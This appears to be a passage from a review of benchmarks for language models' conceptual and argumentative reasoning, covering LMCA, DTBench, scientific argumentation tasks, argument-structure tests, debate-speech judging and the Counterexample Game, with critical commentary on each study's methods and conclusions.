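As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6 ± 2.1. The estimated ceiling is about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, while the best scores on LMCA and ACCoRD were well below their ceilings.

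DTBench is the part most like a logic benchmark because its questions are short and each has one correct answer. LMCA also includes arguments about decision theory, and a model can know the subject well enough to answer almost every closed question but still judge arguments less well than the experts do. Part of the difference may come from the format, since matching an expert's rating on a continuous scale is harder than choosing the right option.

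Fable 5 was Anthropic's best model on many other benchmarks but scored lower than Opus 5 on the index. The leading models from two other companies also scored below another model from the same company. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will begin to saturate around August 2027.

LMCA can also test writing. One model writes a new critique of a position, and another rates it after seeing the rubric and some critiques that experts have rated. The team considers these automatic ratings fairly accurate but has not yet added them to the index.

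### Worthless critiques that sound good

An automatic judge is useful only if it can detect a fluent but empty argument. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested this on 100 critiques that an expert had rated 0.1 or below. The table shows how Qwen 3.6-27B rated them before and after training on LMCA.

| Who wrote the critique | Number | Average rating before training | Rated 0.9 or higher before | Rated 0.9 or higher after |
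|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| People | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained model rated both groups of critiques much too highly, especially the model-written ones. A fluent or confident style may have inflated its ratings. The selection of critiques may also have contributed, because the LMCA team used other models' ratings to choose which model-written critiques to include, and included some because models tended to overrate them.

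The training used only a few hundred expert ratings. The model rated each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained it to concentrate its probability on digits near the expert's rating. Across five ways of splitting the data, training closed about half of the gap between the original Qwen model and Opus 4.8 on critiques outside the training data.

Most of the improvement came from recognising weak critiques, so the model might have learned only to distrust a certain style. To check this, the researchers had the critiques rewritten. The trained model kept its advantage over the untrained one, so it had not just memorised the original wording. Results on Mandarin translations were mixed at first, with the trained model doing worse on two of the five splits. After longer training on one split, its error was 0.0532 in English and 0.0547 in Mandarin, about half the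 error before training in each language.

These checks make the simplest stylistic explanations unlikely, but rewriting preserves some cues, such as how specific an objection is. The model may have learned the LMCA raters' preferences as well as something about good arguments. Ratings from experts who had no part in the training data would help separate the two.

### Scientific argumentation

In *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, dated September 2025 but posted in November 2026, Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025) make a stronger claim that logical ability fails to transfer. They tested OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three small Llama models on seven tasks based on research papers, peer reviews and grant proposals. Four of the tasks involve labelling parts of an argument. The table shows accuracy in percent.

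| Task | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the testable claims in a grant abstract | 96.0 | 93.5 | 72.5 |
| Say whether a sentence supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither | 99.0 | 94.5 | 82.5 |
| Say whether relevant evidence supports or refutes a claim | 86.0 | 86.5 | 76.0 |
| Say whether an author's reply agrees with a reviewer, disputes the point or does neither | 49.5 | 32.5 | 40.0 |

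The 99% in the second row means little. The right answer was "neither" for 196 of the 200 test items, so always giving that answer would score 98%.

The last task, stance detection, is the main evidence of failure. Its three labels are about equally common, so guessing would score around 33%, and o3 did only moderately better. But some labels are hard to justify from what the model sees. In one printed example, a reviewer worries that the training and test data may overlap and asks how the authors made a reconstruction. In the sentence to be labelled, the author replies that every valid output remains valid after rotation, scaling and translation. The sentence is labelled as agreeing with the reviewer, though nothing in it indicates agreement. If many items are like this one, even a careful reader would score badly without the rest of the reply.

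The other three tasks require writing, including replying to a reviewer's criticism and summarising several reviews. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona conclude that models can reorganise existing arguments but can't construct new ones. They base this partly on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a text shares, in the same order, with a stored answer. By this measure, o3 scored 9.9 on replies and 14.0 on summaries.

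Word overlap is a poor way to mark an argument. If the real author promised to revise the introduction, a model's convincing defense of it would share few words with that reply and score low. On BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words instead of requiring exact matches, o3 scored 84.3 on replies and 83.9 on summaries, so the gap disappears. But BERTScore also measures similarity to a stored answer, so neither measure shows whether o3's replies were good.

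The study also can't establish whether training in maths and logic helps with scientific argument. That would require comparing versions of the same model with and without the training, and the models tested here differ in size, maker and much else. Still, o3 was more accurate than every Llama model on all four labelling tasks, which is at least as consistent with some transfer as with none. The results show that two reasoning models from early 2025 had trouble with one labelling task, but not that reasoning skills failed to transfer.

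Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona also trained Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Gemini wrote short justifications for 3,000 correctly labelled examples, and the Llama models learned to imitate them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers, consistent reasoning, use of the source text and the right format. The larger model outperformed o3 on stance detection, but it had been trained on examples from the same dataset, while o3's prompt included none.

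Some of the improvement probably came from learning to answer in the required form. Before training, the smaller model scored 16% on stance detection, about half what it would have scored by guessing. Better labels also didn't depend on rewarding consistent reasoning, since the smaller model's accuracy at finding claims was 84.75% with that reward and 99% without it.

The researchers report that scores on a question-answering task improved during reinforcement learning, which didn't include that task, and they take this as a sign of transfer. But the earlier imitation stage did include the task, and the detailed results for the smaller model show no improvement, with a ROUGE-L score of 19.6 before reinforcement learning and 19.4 after.

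### Finding the missing part of an argument

The Argument Reasoning Tasks test whether a model can follow the structure of a real argument. In *Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues (2025) took essays, debates, medical abstracts and other texts in which annotators had marked what supports what. They removed one or two parts of an argument and asked the model to choose what was missing from five options, with the wrong ones taken from elsewhere in the same text. The missing part can be a stated premise, a conclusion or an intermediate step, whereas in the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task it is always an unstated premise.

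Gemechu and colleagues' benchmark has 112,212 questions from seven collections. On questions about chains of reasoning, GPT-4o scored between 48.6% and 65.1% on six of the collections, where guessing would score 20%. The paper concludes that language models can't understand the structure of arguments. That is too strong, because GPT-4o did far better than chance and the annotators themselves often disagreed about the structure. Their agreement was 0.6 on Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for chance in the same way as the earlier formula for test scores.

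The models tested are also old. On one of the hardest tasks, choosing two premises that independently support a conclusion, the early reasoning model o1-preview scored 42.0% and GPT-4o scored 32.2%. The gap suggests that reasoning training may help, although the two models may differ in other ways.

GPT-4o did worse when it had to write the missing part itself. Two experts marked 95 of its answers and accepted suitable ones that differed from the original, but it still scored 25.8%. It mostly copied or joined sentences already in the text. The experts' marks are better evidence about constructing arguments than word overlap is, though their agreement was only moderate (κ = 0.44).

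### Debate speeches and pairs of arguments

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models as judges of debate speeches. The 631 speeches average 614 words, and 15 people had rated how good an opening speech each one was, from 1 to 5. Expert debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and older computer systems generated or assembled the rest. Some models agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

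The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did but often rated them lower. Qwen 72B rated GPT-2's speeches about 1.5 on average, nearly two points below the human average. The speeches also came from sources of very different quality, so a judge could do fairly well just by telling expert speeches from crude machine-written ones, without assessing the arguments closely.

Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 speeches on the same topics. Five judge models all rated them above the experts' speeches, on average. These ratings are weak evidence that GPT-4.1 argues better than experts. No people rated the new speeches, and the experts' speeches were transcripts of spoken performances, which usually read less smoothly than written text. The untrained Qwen judge also gave high ratings to some worthless model-written critiques.

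Another approach is to ask which of two arguments is better. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, used 13,952 comparisons among 1,271 arguments on 20 topics. The comparisons cover logic, persuasiveness and how much an argument helps to resolve a disagreement. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns the results into a ranking by giving each argument a strength *γ*:

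probability that people prefer *i* to *j* = *γ*ᵢ / (*γ*ᵢ + *γ*ⱼ)

If one argument has three times the strength of another, for example, people should prefer it 75% of the time.

The best of 12 open models, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, agreed moderately with people on individual pairs (κ = 0.493). Its rankings correlated with theirs at 0.327 to 0.477, depending on the type of correlation. But only one crowd worker judged each pair, so there is no way to tell whether the model's agreement with people is close to the level of agreement between two people or far below it.

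### The Counterexample Game

Extended argument also involves responding to objections, sometimes over many rounds. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested this with definitions of 20 concepts, including friend, game and lying. One copy of a model gives a counterexample to a definition, another revises the definition, and the process repeats.

One counterexample to the definition "A game is an activity done for fun" was a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game. All five human raters and Claude Opus 4.5 accepted it. Another counterexample was children's make-believe without fixed rules. Opus 4.5 accepted it, but four of the five raters replied that make-believe without rules isn't a game.

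This difference was typical. Of 60 counterexamples written by Opus 4.5, the human raters accepted an average of 32%, while Opus 4.5 accepted 60%. In 96 of the 108 cases where a person and the model disagreed, the model was more lenient. The human raters also disagreed with each other, with pairwise kappas between 0.10 and 0.38. They were the two researchers and three graduate students from the same university, so they too may share standards that other philosophers would reject.

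In longer runs, three models from different companies took turns for 50 rounds. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but accuracy, as rated by Opus 4.5, stopped improving after the second round. The share of counterexamples that were valid fell from 48% to 9%. The models were mostly repairing faults that didn't exist, and the definitions turned into lists of special cases. Showing the models all the earlier rounds didn't help.

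A good definition should have few valid counterexamples, so a fall in their number isn't bad in itself. But the prompt asked for a counterexample every time, and the definitions had not become more accurate after the first two rounds. No people played the game under the same conditions, so the study doesn't show whether philosophers would have done better in 50 quick rounds. It does show that a model may find a real fault in a simple definition and still fail to make progress over a long exchange, a weakness that single critiques can't reveal.

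### Tests with longer texts

Most of these tests use short texts. The LMCA positions described above are each a paragraph or less, although the dataset also includes some longer pieces, such as blog posts. A 614-word debate speech takes up a page or two. For the longer scientific argumentation tasks, Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona used software to select passages from the papers and reviews, so the models they trained didn't have to follow the full texts.

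The scientific papers in the Argument Reasoning Tasks are many pages long and contain an average of 324 marked parts, compared with between 5 and 26 for the other collections. Yet GPT-4o did best on them, scoring 90.5% on chains of reasoning. Gemechu and colleagues explain that the wrong options came from all over a long paper, so many were about a different subject from the missing part. The model could rule these out without following the argument.

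DebateBench, which Cooper and colleagues call the work most similar to theirs, contains transcripts of competitive debates with judges' ratings of each speech. To judge a late speech well, a model would need to remember what earlier speakers said and notice which points nobody had answered. Eighteen of LMCA's positions are adapted from DebateBench, but rating one critique of one position doesn't require a model to keep track of a whole debate.
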